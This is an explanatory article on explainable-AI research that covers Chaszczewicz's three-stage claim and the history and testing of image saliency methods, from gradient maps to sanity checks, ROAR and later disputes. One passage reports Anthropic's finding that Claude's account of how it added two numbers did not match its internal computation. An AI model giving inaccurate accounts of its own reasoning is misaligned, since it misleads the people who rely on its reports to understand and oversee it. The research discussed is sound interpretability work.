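# The three-stage pattern in explainable-AI research: simple demonstrations, failed tests and contradictory evaluations

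## Explanation methods and the claim that they pass through three stages

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to show why a trained model gave the output it did. Its main tools are explanation methods, or explainers, which take a trained model, usually with one input, and return an explanation of the output. The explanation may be a heat map laid over a photograph, a ranking of the words in a film review, or a paragraph of text. Much of the demand for explainers comes from medicine, lending and criminal justice, where models that nobody can follow step by step already inform decisions.

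In 2023 Alicja Chaszczewicz, a researcher at Stanford, argued that explanation methods repeatedly pass through the same three stages. In her account, researchers introduce a method with simple demonstrations, broader tests expose its limits, and further evaluations then contradict one another. Judging that claim requires knowing what these methods do and why they are so hard to test.

### What a model computes

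A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, software feeds the model examples, measures the error in its outputs and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The weights stay fixed after training. Nobody writes the rules the model ends up following. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes research on the company's Claude models, the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

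An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values and puts out a score for each class it knows; its answer is the class with the highest score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained such a model on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, so every picture produced 1,000 scores. To explain a score, they began with the easiest case, a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

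S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here the weights are the explanation, because the size of a pixel's weight determines how much changing that pixel changes the score. In a deep network, pixels interact across many layers and no weight belongs to any one pixel, so the weights can't be read this way.

The gradient of a score is a list of numbers, one per pixel, giving how fast the score would rise or fall if that pixel alone changed by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues used these numbers as the weights of a linear model that approximates the network close to one particular image, and ranked the pixels by the size of their weights. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that the gradient gives the exact effect of infinitesimal changes to single pixels, but that this does not make it a correct list of the causes of a prediction. Suppose a score equals x or 1, whichever is smaller,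 and the input has x = 5. Changing x slightly leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero, but setting x to 0 lowers the score to 0. Whether x matters to the score therefore depends on which change is considered.

### What an explainer returns

Most of the explanation methods in this history are post hoc, meaning that people apply them after training to a model that wasn't designed to be readable. Their most common output is an attribution, which *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as an importance score for each input feature, such as a pixel, a time point or a word. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a picture called a saliency map.

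Formally, an input with D features gets a list of D numbers. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, set out one widespread way to compute them. Take the model's output f(x), alter part j of the input, run the model again, and let the importance of part j be the difference:

eⱼ = f(x) − f(x with part j altered)

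If a classifier gives a photograph a "bird" score of 0.9, and the score falls to 0.3 when someone paints out the beak, the beak gets an importance score of 0.6, the size of the drop. This method requires no access to the model's internals and works on photographs, spreadsheets and heart traces. That generality encourages the hope that an explainer can be task-agnostic, meaning reliable for any model, data or use of the explanation. Chaszczewicz challenges this hope.

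### Plausible explanations that do not match the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two easily confused qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person, and faithfulness is how well it matches what the model computed. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

Researchers at Anthropic found a small, clear example in how Claude adds numbers. When a user asks Claude how it worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, it describes the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. The researchers traced the model's internal activity during the sum and found two parallel paths, one producing a rough estimate of the answer and the other determining its last digit. Claude's explanation is correct arithmetic, but it doesn't describe how the model got to 95. This is probably because the model learned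 to explain sums by imitating human explanations but had to learn to do them "in its head" without such a guide. However, the conclusion that the explanation is unfaithful depends on the tracing technique, which is itself an explanation method. Anthropic acknowledges that the technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may add artifacts.

For a sum, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful or merely plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because nothing about it would make the judge suspicious.

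A strange-looking heat map may also mean either that the explainer failed or that it worked and the model had learned something strange. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of how researchers test explainers, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) stress that people cannot distinguish these cases by visual inspection. Researchers still use it. In *PulmoX-Net*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) had clinicians review the heat maps of a chest X-ray classifier. Such a review can establish that the highlighted regions make medical sense (plausibility), but the classifier may still have relied on something else.

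### Why explanations are hard to check

Explanation methods are needed only when a model's real reasoning is unknown, so their explanations can't be checked directly against that reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement should play no part in testing whether an explanation is faithful. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the problem that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown.

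An explanation can predict a model's outputs fairly well and still describe its workings falsely. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history but not race. Because both factors correlate with race in the available data, a second, simpler model based on race could reproduce most of the predictions, and would wrongly "explain" them by the person being black. Rudin also argues that every explanation of a black box, a model too complicated or too secret for anyone to follow, must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself. That seems too strong, because an explanation can leave things out without misstating what it includes. But it does mean that users need to know where an explanation stops being accurate, and explanation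 methods rarely provide that information.

Researchers can test an explanation by deriving a consequence from it and checking whether that consequence holds. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that such a check must be capable of refuting the explanation. One case from Karvonen and colleagues meets this condition. The language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, and the proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. If so, renaming them "a" and "b" should remove the error. After the renaming, the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts. This result supports the explanation, but the explanation concerns only the model's behaviour and not its internal computation.

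Researchers often use three substitutes for the missing answer key. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed one of them, the randomization test, in which researchers replace the model's learned weights or its training labels with random ones and check that the explanation changes. An explainer that returns the same map for a trained model and a randomized one cannot be reporting what the model learned. Nauta and colleagues note that passing the test is necessary for correctness but far from sufficient.

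A removal test deletes the parts of an input that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model's output or accuracy changes. But a photograph with holes in it differs from the training data (a distribution shift), so the damage itself may cause the change. Baer and colleagues add that the results can depend on how the experimenter alters the parts.

In tests with planted ground truth, researchers build data in which only certain parts determine the label, then check whether the explainer finds those parts. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that this is ambiguous, because the model may use different parts from the ones that determine the label. If a bird's beak and wings both identify its species but the model has learned to use only the beak, an explainer that ignores the wings describes the model correctly but scores lower on the test.

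None of these has an agreed standard version. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a systematic review that counted more than 400 metrics for explanations, in 41 families. With so many metrics, two careful teams can easily reach different conclusions about which method is best.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doctors and loan officers need more than faithfulness from an explainer. They also need it to help with an end task, such as spotting the model's mistakes or deciding whether to take its advice. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by how close they come to such a task. Application-grounded evaluation tests real experts on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. It is expensive, but it gives the strongest evidence because it measures how well the system serves its purpose. Human-grounded evaluation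 uses lay people and a simplified task. In forward simulation, for instance, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and computes a proxy for quality. The substitutes described above belong to this level. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question.

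Researchers have mostly skipped that step. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explainer at major computer-science conferences. Only 22% included a user study, and 23% of those used domain experts, or about one paper in twenty overall. A wider count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), found that 0.7% of papers had evidence from a human evaluation. That count relied on searching titles and abstracts for words suggesting human participants, so it will have missed some studies, and the true figure is probably higher.

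An explanation method can improve on a computed metric without helping its users, at least in a task as artificial as the one Baer and colleagues used. They asked 200 participants to predict how a simulated AI would classify time series, using highlighted regions that overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no less accurate at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did well above chance. Some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

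### Chaszczewicz's claim

Chaszczewicz describes a three-stage pattern that recurs "regardless of data type, explanation unit, or timeline". In outline:

1. Researchers present a new kind of explainer in simple settings, with no guarantee that it will work in real applications.
2. Variants multiply, and broader evaluation reveals limitations and raises doubts about reliability.
3. Further evaluations give inconsistent results, so nobody can determine which method suits which task, and the idea of a universally applicable explainer falls.

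The evidence comes from three cases: saliency maps for images, attention weights for text (the numbers a language model uses to mix information from different words) and explainers for graph networks (models that take linked points as input, such as the atoms of a molecule). Chaszczewicz concludes that people should treat explanations without explicit task-relevant guarantees as black boxes themselves: "They can be useful but should not be trusted." This conclusion doesn't apply to explainers with solid evidence that they work for the task at hand, and Chaszczewicz calls for more of them.

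Chaszczewicz argues from three chosen cases in this workshop paper, which is expressly not a survey. Chaszczewicz gives no rule for choosing the cases and doesn't count the families of methods that developed differently. The cases are also not independent, because researchers carried gradient-based methods over from images to graphs and tested them again there. Chaszczewicz mentions that two other methods, LIME and SHAP, have similar problems but doesn't trace their history. The paper therefore shows that the sequence can occur in quite different settings, but not how often it occurs.

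The first stage is the easiest to check quantitatively, and the evidence for it is weaker than the outline suggests. In Nauta and colleagues' sample, 33% of the papers introducing an explainer offered only anecdotal examples, a share that was falling, while 58% included some quantitative evaluation. Those evaluations were not always broad, since 73 of the papers measured exactly one property. Often that property was coherence, meaning agreement with what people already believe, which is close to plausibility.

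The second stage may be almost inevitable. Jacovi and Goldberg observed that an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which means that anyone who looks for a counterexample will find one. They expected negative results to continue for every method and called this trend unproductive. If they are right, we learn little from a failed test about whether an explanation method is good enough for a particular use. They proposed grading faithfulness by model, task and region of the input instead.

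That leaves the third stage as the part of the claim with most at stake, and its significance depends on the kind of contradiction. Two studies can find the same explainer faithful on film reviews and unfaithful on question answering without conflicting. Together, they would be evidence against task-agnostic explainers but would not cast doubt on the tests. Opposite results for the same explainer, model and task would be more damaging because they would call the tests themselves into question. The claim would gain support if the three stages also appeared, in order, in families of methods that Chaszczewicz did not select. It would lose support if a family had faced demanding tests from its first publication, if its evaluations had come to agree over time (even that the method fails), or if one explainer had kept proving reliable on new models and tasks.

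## Image saliency maps, 2013–2019: maps judged by eye, then tested

Saliency maps for image classifiers are the first of Chaszczewicz's three cases. Between 2013 and 2017, researchers proposed a series of methods for producing these maps, nearly all based on the gradient of a class score, and mostly compared the results by eye. In 2018, two studies from Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, tested the maps without relying on visual judgment, and several popular methods did badly. Been Kim co-authored both studies and one of the methods they tested.

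### The gradient as a map

Simonyan and colleagues needed only one backward pass through the network to get the gradient for every pixel. Backpropagation, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, works back from the output layer by layer, and it can carry on down to the pixels. A colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so it has three gradients. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest and ignored its sign:

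Mᵢ = maximum over colours of |∂S/∂xᵢ|

S is the score of the chosen class, and xᵢ is a colour value of pixel i. The map is bright where a tiny change in that value would raise or lower the score most.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels in a saliency map to lie on the object, and they tested this in a public contest in 2013 that required entrants to draw boxes around the objects in photographs. They derived their boxes from saliency maps, although their network had learned only from image labels. With five guesses per image, they got 46.4% of the test images wrong. The winner's error was 29.9%, and the group's own 2012 entry, which had learned from marked objects, had an error of 50%. Gradients therefore do tend to gather on objects, but this doesn't settle whether they explain the score, because if a classifier identifies boats by the water around them, a faithful map should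 highlight the water.

### Variations on the gradient

Raw gradient maps look speckled and go blank where the model's score has levelled off. Several of the fixes researchers proposed became standard tools.

Guided Backpropagation came out of a paper on something else. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, showed that image classifiers can do without a common component called pooling, and they wanted a way to picture what had activated a unit deep inside such a network. Most units in these networks are ReLUs, which pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Ordinary backpropagation sends the signal R from the layer above back through a ReLU only if the unit was active. Guided Backpropagation also blocks negative signals:

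R(below) = R(above) if the unit was active and R(above) > 0; otherwise 0

Guided backpropagation produces much sharper pictures by removing, at every layer, the signals from neurons that lower the chosen unit's activation. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the result is no longer a true gradient.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, described a simpler change, which is to multiply each gradient by the pixel's own value:

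Eᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input estimates how much the score would drop if a pixel were set to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model but can be badly off for a deep network. Shrikumar and colleagues used it mainly as a comparison for their own method, DeepLIFT. They trained a network to detect two short DNA patterns that had to occur together. In the example they plotted, DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, while gradient times input missed one. This was an early but very small test with planted ground truth.

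Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier holds a stack of small grids called feature maps, each recording where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient over each grid Aₖ to get a weight for it, add up the weighted grids and discard negative totals:

αₖ = average over grid positions of ∂S/∂Aₖ

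L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grids measured 14 by 14, so the Grad-CAM map is a blurry patch, but it usefully moves with the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, it covers the cat when S is the cat score and the dog when S is the dog score. Guided Backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for the two animals, which in hindsight was a warning. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the patch by the Guided Backpropagation map and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

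Integrated Gradients deals with scores that have levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a neutral baseline x′, usually a black image, and fade the real image in step by step. They average the gradient over all the steps and multiply it by the pixel's total change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the earlier example, where the score equals x or 1, whichever is smaller, both the gradient and gradient times input are zero at x = 5. But as x goes from 0 to 5, the gradient is 1 for the first fifth of the path and 0 for the rest, so it averages 0.2. Multiplying this average by the input gives 5 × 0.2 = 1, which is how much the score rose. The attributions always add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 steps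 approximate the integral well enough.

SmoothGrad is a treatment for the speckle. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noticed that a pixel's gradient can swing sharply between two images that nobody could tell apart. They reasoned that a local average would mean more than the value at one point, so they added random noise to the image n times and averaged the maps:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

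In "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" (2017), about 50 noisy copies of an image were enough to smooth its saliency map, with noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values. The researchers chose these settings by how the maps looked.

### How researchers compared the maps

Smilkov and colleagues wrote that "there is no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation of sensitivity maps", so they inspected the maps by eye, as earlier researchers had. In a random sample of 200 images, they checked whether the highlights stayed on the object and off the background. For images with two objects, such as a monkey and a spoon, they checked whether the map for "monkey" highlighted the monkey more than the spoon. SmoothGrad's maps looked more coherent than those from the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but tended to fail on plain backgrounds.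 Sundararajan and colleagues also compared their maps by eye with gradient times input, and judged that theirs better reflected the distinctive features of each image.

These criteria measure plausibility. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect a network that relies on scattered pixels, in which case smoothing it away makes the map worse. They also warned that multiplying by the input can put the photograph's own edges into the map, and that it can never highlight a black ball if black has the value zero. The display settings matter too, because a few pixels have such extreme gradients that the map may come out almost entirely black unless those values are capped.

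*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) goes too far when it claims, relying on the SmoothGrad paper, that nobody had evaluated any of these methods quantitatively. Besides the box-drawing contest, Selvaraju and colleagues ran several numerical tests and two studies with people. In one study, 43 online workers saw a map made from a photograph of two objects and had to say which object the map was for. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy, and they were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with Guided Backpropagation.

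Selvaraju and colleagues also tested faithfulness. They covered patches in 2,510 images, recorded how far the model's score fell each time, and compared the resulting ranking of patches with the ranking in each map. Guided Grad-CAM agreed best, with a correlation of 0.261, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.254 and Guided Backpropagation at 0.168. All three correlations are low, and Guided Grad-CAM later failed the next test researchers devised.

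Sundararajan and colleagues had considered experiments but rejected them because, in every test they could think of, a bad result could come from the damaged images, the model or the explainer, and they could not tell which. They turned to axioms instead. One requires that if the image and the baseline differ in a single feature and get different scores, that feature receives some credit. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation violate this axiom. Another requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. They then proved that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to image, only Integrated Gradients always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

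The proof establishes less than it seems to because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, such results fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Other choices can give different answers. In one example, the score is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while a rival rule that averages over several paths, and on which the explainer SHAP builds, splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

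Looking at the maps did lead researchers to some real faults, which they then confirmed by other means. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours in a chemistry network, and Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the network's design. Selvaraju and colleagues saw from Grad-CAM maps that a model trained to tell doctors from nurses relied on faces and hairstyles. In its training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the images, the model's accuracy on a fairer test set rose from 82% to 90%.

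### Sanity checks

Adebayo and colleagues ran two randomization tests. The first replaces the model's weights with random numbers, and they ran it in two versions. In the cascading version, they randomized the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the first layer, drawing a new map at each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that most of these studies use. In the second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact, to see which layers a map depended on. They ran the same tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

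In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of the digit and clothing images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They trained networks on the shuffled labels until they got more than 95% of the training images right. Since the labels no longer followed any rule, a network could only do this by memorizing them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared the maps from a network trained this way with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

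"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured the similarity of each pair of maps in four ways instead of judging it by eye. Two of the measures were Spearman rank correlations, one computed on signed pixel values and the other on absolute values. This correlation compares the order of the pixels from lowest to highest, with 1 meaning the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The other two measures, the structural similarity index and a comparison of edge directions, respond to visual structure. As a control, the paper compared genuine maps with random noise, which gave values close to zero on all four measures.

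The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomization tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomized. For an X-ray of a child's hand, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate age from bones and for one with entirely random weights. SmoothGrad's maps, like the plain gradient's, changed substantially when the network was trained on random labels.

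Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. When pixel values kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values it stayed high, as did the two structural measures, and the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised. Which result matters depends on how people read the map. Someone who sees positive and negative pixels in different colours might notice the change, while someone who sees only brightness may not.

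Whether a method passes also depends on the measure. By the structural similarity index, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues set no threshold for how much a map must change, so "passed" is a judgement based on several measures and on how the maps look.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" explained the failures by comparing the maps with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes between light and dark. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembles some saliency maps. The paper also showed how a network can produce outlines without having learned anything, using a single layer that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image and adds up the results. In this network, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the units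 around it are active. Across a uniform patch of sky, the pattern of active units is constant, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at the border of a bird's wing, so an outline appears there even if the filter is random. A viewer who already knows that the picture shows a bird will readily mistake this outline for the reason the network answered "bird".

Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests as guidance for new methods rather than as a judgment of existing ones, and later researchers disputed how much failing a test proves. The result is strong within those limits because the tests don't require knowing the correct explanation.

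### A four-pixel example

The mixed result for gradient times input is easy to reproduce by hand with a four-pixel image and a linear model, whose gradient is its list of weights. The test replaces those weights with random ones.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Trained weights | 3 | 1 | −2 | 5 |
| Random weights | −1 | −2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
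| Gradient × input, trained | 0 | 5 | −8 | 0 |
| Gradient × input, random | 0 | −10 | 6 | 0 |

Without signs, the two maps are (0, 5, 8, 0) and (0, 10, 6, 0). In both, the outer pixels are dark and the inner ones bright, so the map has kept the shape of the input although the model has changed. Ranked from lowest to highest, with ties sharing a rank, the pixels are (1.5, 3, 4, 1.5) and (1.5, 4, 3, 1.5), with a correlation of about 0.78. With signs, the order reverses completely and the correlation is −1.

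For this image, the first correlation would be at least 0.78 with any non-zero weights, because the two black pixels always get zero and the other two can at most swap places. The plain gradient has no such minimum. Its absolute values are (3, 1, 2, 5) for the trained model and (1, 2, 1.5, 0.5) for the random one, which rank the pixels in opposite orders and so give a correlation of −1. The two values of −1 result from the choice of weights, and both correlations would average about zero over many random draws.

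Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same maps as gradient times input here, because a linear model's gradient is constant along the path. (Adebayo and colleagues' formula for this case has a stray factor of ½, which would not affect any ranking.) A handwritten digit on a black background is a larger version of the same situation, and Adebayo and colleagues found the effect particularly strong there.

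### Remove and retrain

Passing a randomization test doesn't show that the bright pixels are the important ones. Removal tests address that question, but Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that they can mislead. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, labels 76.7% of ImageNet's test images correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the information had survived the deletion. The original network failed mainly because it hadn't been trained on such images, which is the distribution shift that Sundararajan and colleagues had worried about.

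Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore deletes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images and trains a new network on what remains. If accuracy drops sharply, the deleted pixels held information that the rest of the image could not replace. They deleted 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. They used three datasets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). For comparison, they also deleted random pixels and pixels chosen by an edge detector.

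The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy, in per cent, after 90% of the pixels were deleted. Lower accuracy indicates a better explainer.

| Pixels deleted according to | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random choice | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
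| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

All three basic methods did worse than random choice on all three datasets, and worse than the edge detector. Hooker and colleagues also applied SmoothGrad to each method, and at this level of deletion those versions also did worse than random choice. On Birdsnap, deleting the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest when applied to the plain gradient lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

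Hooker and colleagues write that the basic methods were worse than random at every level of deletion, but their results include exceptions. With 10% of the pixels removed, Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random choice on all three datasets (on ImageNet, 72.3% against 72.7%). Its SmoothGrad version did better than random choice at both 10% and 30%. These margins are small compared with the losses at 90%, but they might matter more to someone who looks only at the brightest tenth of a map.

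Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than anything else. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of the average. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the gap. They noticed that both methods tend to delete whole objects, while the others delete scattered pixels, which a network can often infer from their neighbours. But this difference can't explain why the basic methods did worse than random deletion, which is scattered too.

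The basic maps did poorly partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient counted as one of the least important. When they squared the values first, which ranks pixels by magnitude alone, all three methods did slightly better than random choice. Simonyan and colleagues had used absolute values. The poor result for "the gradient" therefore applies to a signed version of it, and their 2013 map would probably have done only slightly better than chance.

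Retraining also means that the network being tested is not the one the map describes, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. In their own demonstration, they generated artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and deliberately ranked the other 12 as most important. As they removed features in that order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone. They took this as proof that ROAR had detected a bad ranking. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 to estimate that noise and subtract it, so the original model did depend on them. ROAR measures which pixels hold information that a new network can't find elsewhere, and these can differ from the pixels the original network used. Later critics of the test took up this difference.

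ROAR did not include Grad-CAM or gradient times input, so only some of the methods went through both ROAR and the randomization tests. Guided Backpropagation did badly in both. The plain gradient passed the randomization tests, but its signed form did worse in ROAR than a random ranking of pixels. These two results are compatible because a map can change with every weight in the network and still rank the pixels poorly.

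## Image saliency maps, 2019–2026: disputes over the tests

The randomization tests and ROAR were the first demanding evaluations of saliency maps, and other researchers soon began to evaluate the tests. They found that an explainer's result could depend on which images the experimenter used, whether the maps kept their plus and minus signs, and whether the experimenter deleted or kept the top-ranked pixels. These findings make several of the conclusions from 2018 look much less secure.

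### Randomization tests depend on the task

Guided Backpropagation failed the randomization tests because its maps looked the same for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that two maps can also match because both are correct. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network's map should highlight it. An untrained network's map may highlight it too, if the network responds to the strokes and not to the empty background. Yona and Greenfeld suspected a similar effect with ImageNet photographs, many of which show a single centred object.

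They framed this as a problem of cause and effect. The question is whether switching from a random model to a trained one changes the map. But the task determines both what the trained model has learned and which images the experimenter uses, so it could distort the comparison. Their remedy is to measure the change separately for each task t and average the results:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(T = t | X = x)

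S is the map for image x, Mₜ is a model trained on task t, M′ is a random model, and the last term is the probability that image x comes from task t. The original test covers only natural tasks, such as reading digits. Yona and Greenfeld call the distortion confounding, which may be the wrong word, because the experimenter holds the image fixed and chooses the model directly. Their practical point is that how much training changes a map depends on what the network learned to do, and this holds whatever the distortion is called.

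To show this, they randomly chose half of the digits, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. Guided Backpropagation's map for this network clearly differed from its map for a random network, even on an undamaged digit. They then added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. Both networks were 99% accurate. The maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

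The last experiment used pairs of photographs, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and bananas and the other from a group that included baboons and payphones. The label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. After fine-tuning on these pairs, a network reached about 77% accuracy. In the published example, Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but it highlighted both photographs for a random network and for the same network before fine-tuning.

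Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass on these tasks. The evidence is limited, since Yona and Greenfeld tested only two methods and compared example maps by eye. It also does not show that Guided Backpropagation passes on the ordinary photographs that Adebayo and colleagues used. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that a carefully run randomization test may be so easy to pass that it cannot distinguish between explainers.

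### Noise passes, and a faithful map may not

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) started from a contradiction between the removal test and the randomization test. The researchers ran both on ImageNet classifiers, averaging over 1,000 images. For the removal test, they covered the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image, one after another, with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction weakened. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. In the randomization test, Guided Backpropagation and LRP did badly. Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP and so had a stake in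 the result, but their explanation for the contradiction can be judged separately from that stake.

Part of the explanation lies in the structural similarity index, one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used to compare maps. It multiplies a term for average brightness by a term for shared structure:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero. If each has a variance of 1 and C is 0.01, the term is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. An explainer that ignored the model and returned fresh noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which helps explain why the gradient-based methods scored well. Low similarity after randomization may mean that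 the map depends on the model, or only that the map is noisy.

The other part concerns the randomized network. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the layers from the output downwards, so at most steps the lower layers kept their learned weights. If those layers don't respond to a pixel on a smooth lake, the upper layers can't respond to it either, whatever their weights, so a faithful map has to leave that pixel dark both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues saw this in VGG-16, an older image classifier. After they randomized every layer above the twelfth, LRP maps still left the lake and the grass dark and highlighted a face and the outline of a fish.

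Units that respond strongly tend to stay influential when weights are randomized. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights happen to give the stronger group a positive total. Binder and colleagues derived a formula that gives the weaker group about a 3% chance of having a larger total. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of such a network, its 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a saliency map that changed completely would have misdescribed the network.

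The sign of the scores also matters, as in the four-pixel example. Binder and colleagues cite a note by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, in which the method passed the cascading test when its scores kept their signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the explainers it tested, all those that leave the gradient unmodified responded to randomization.

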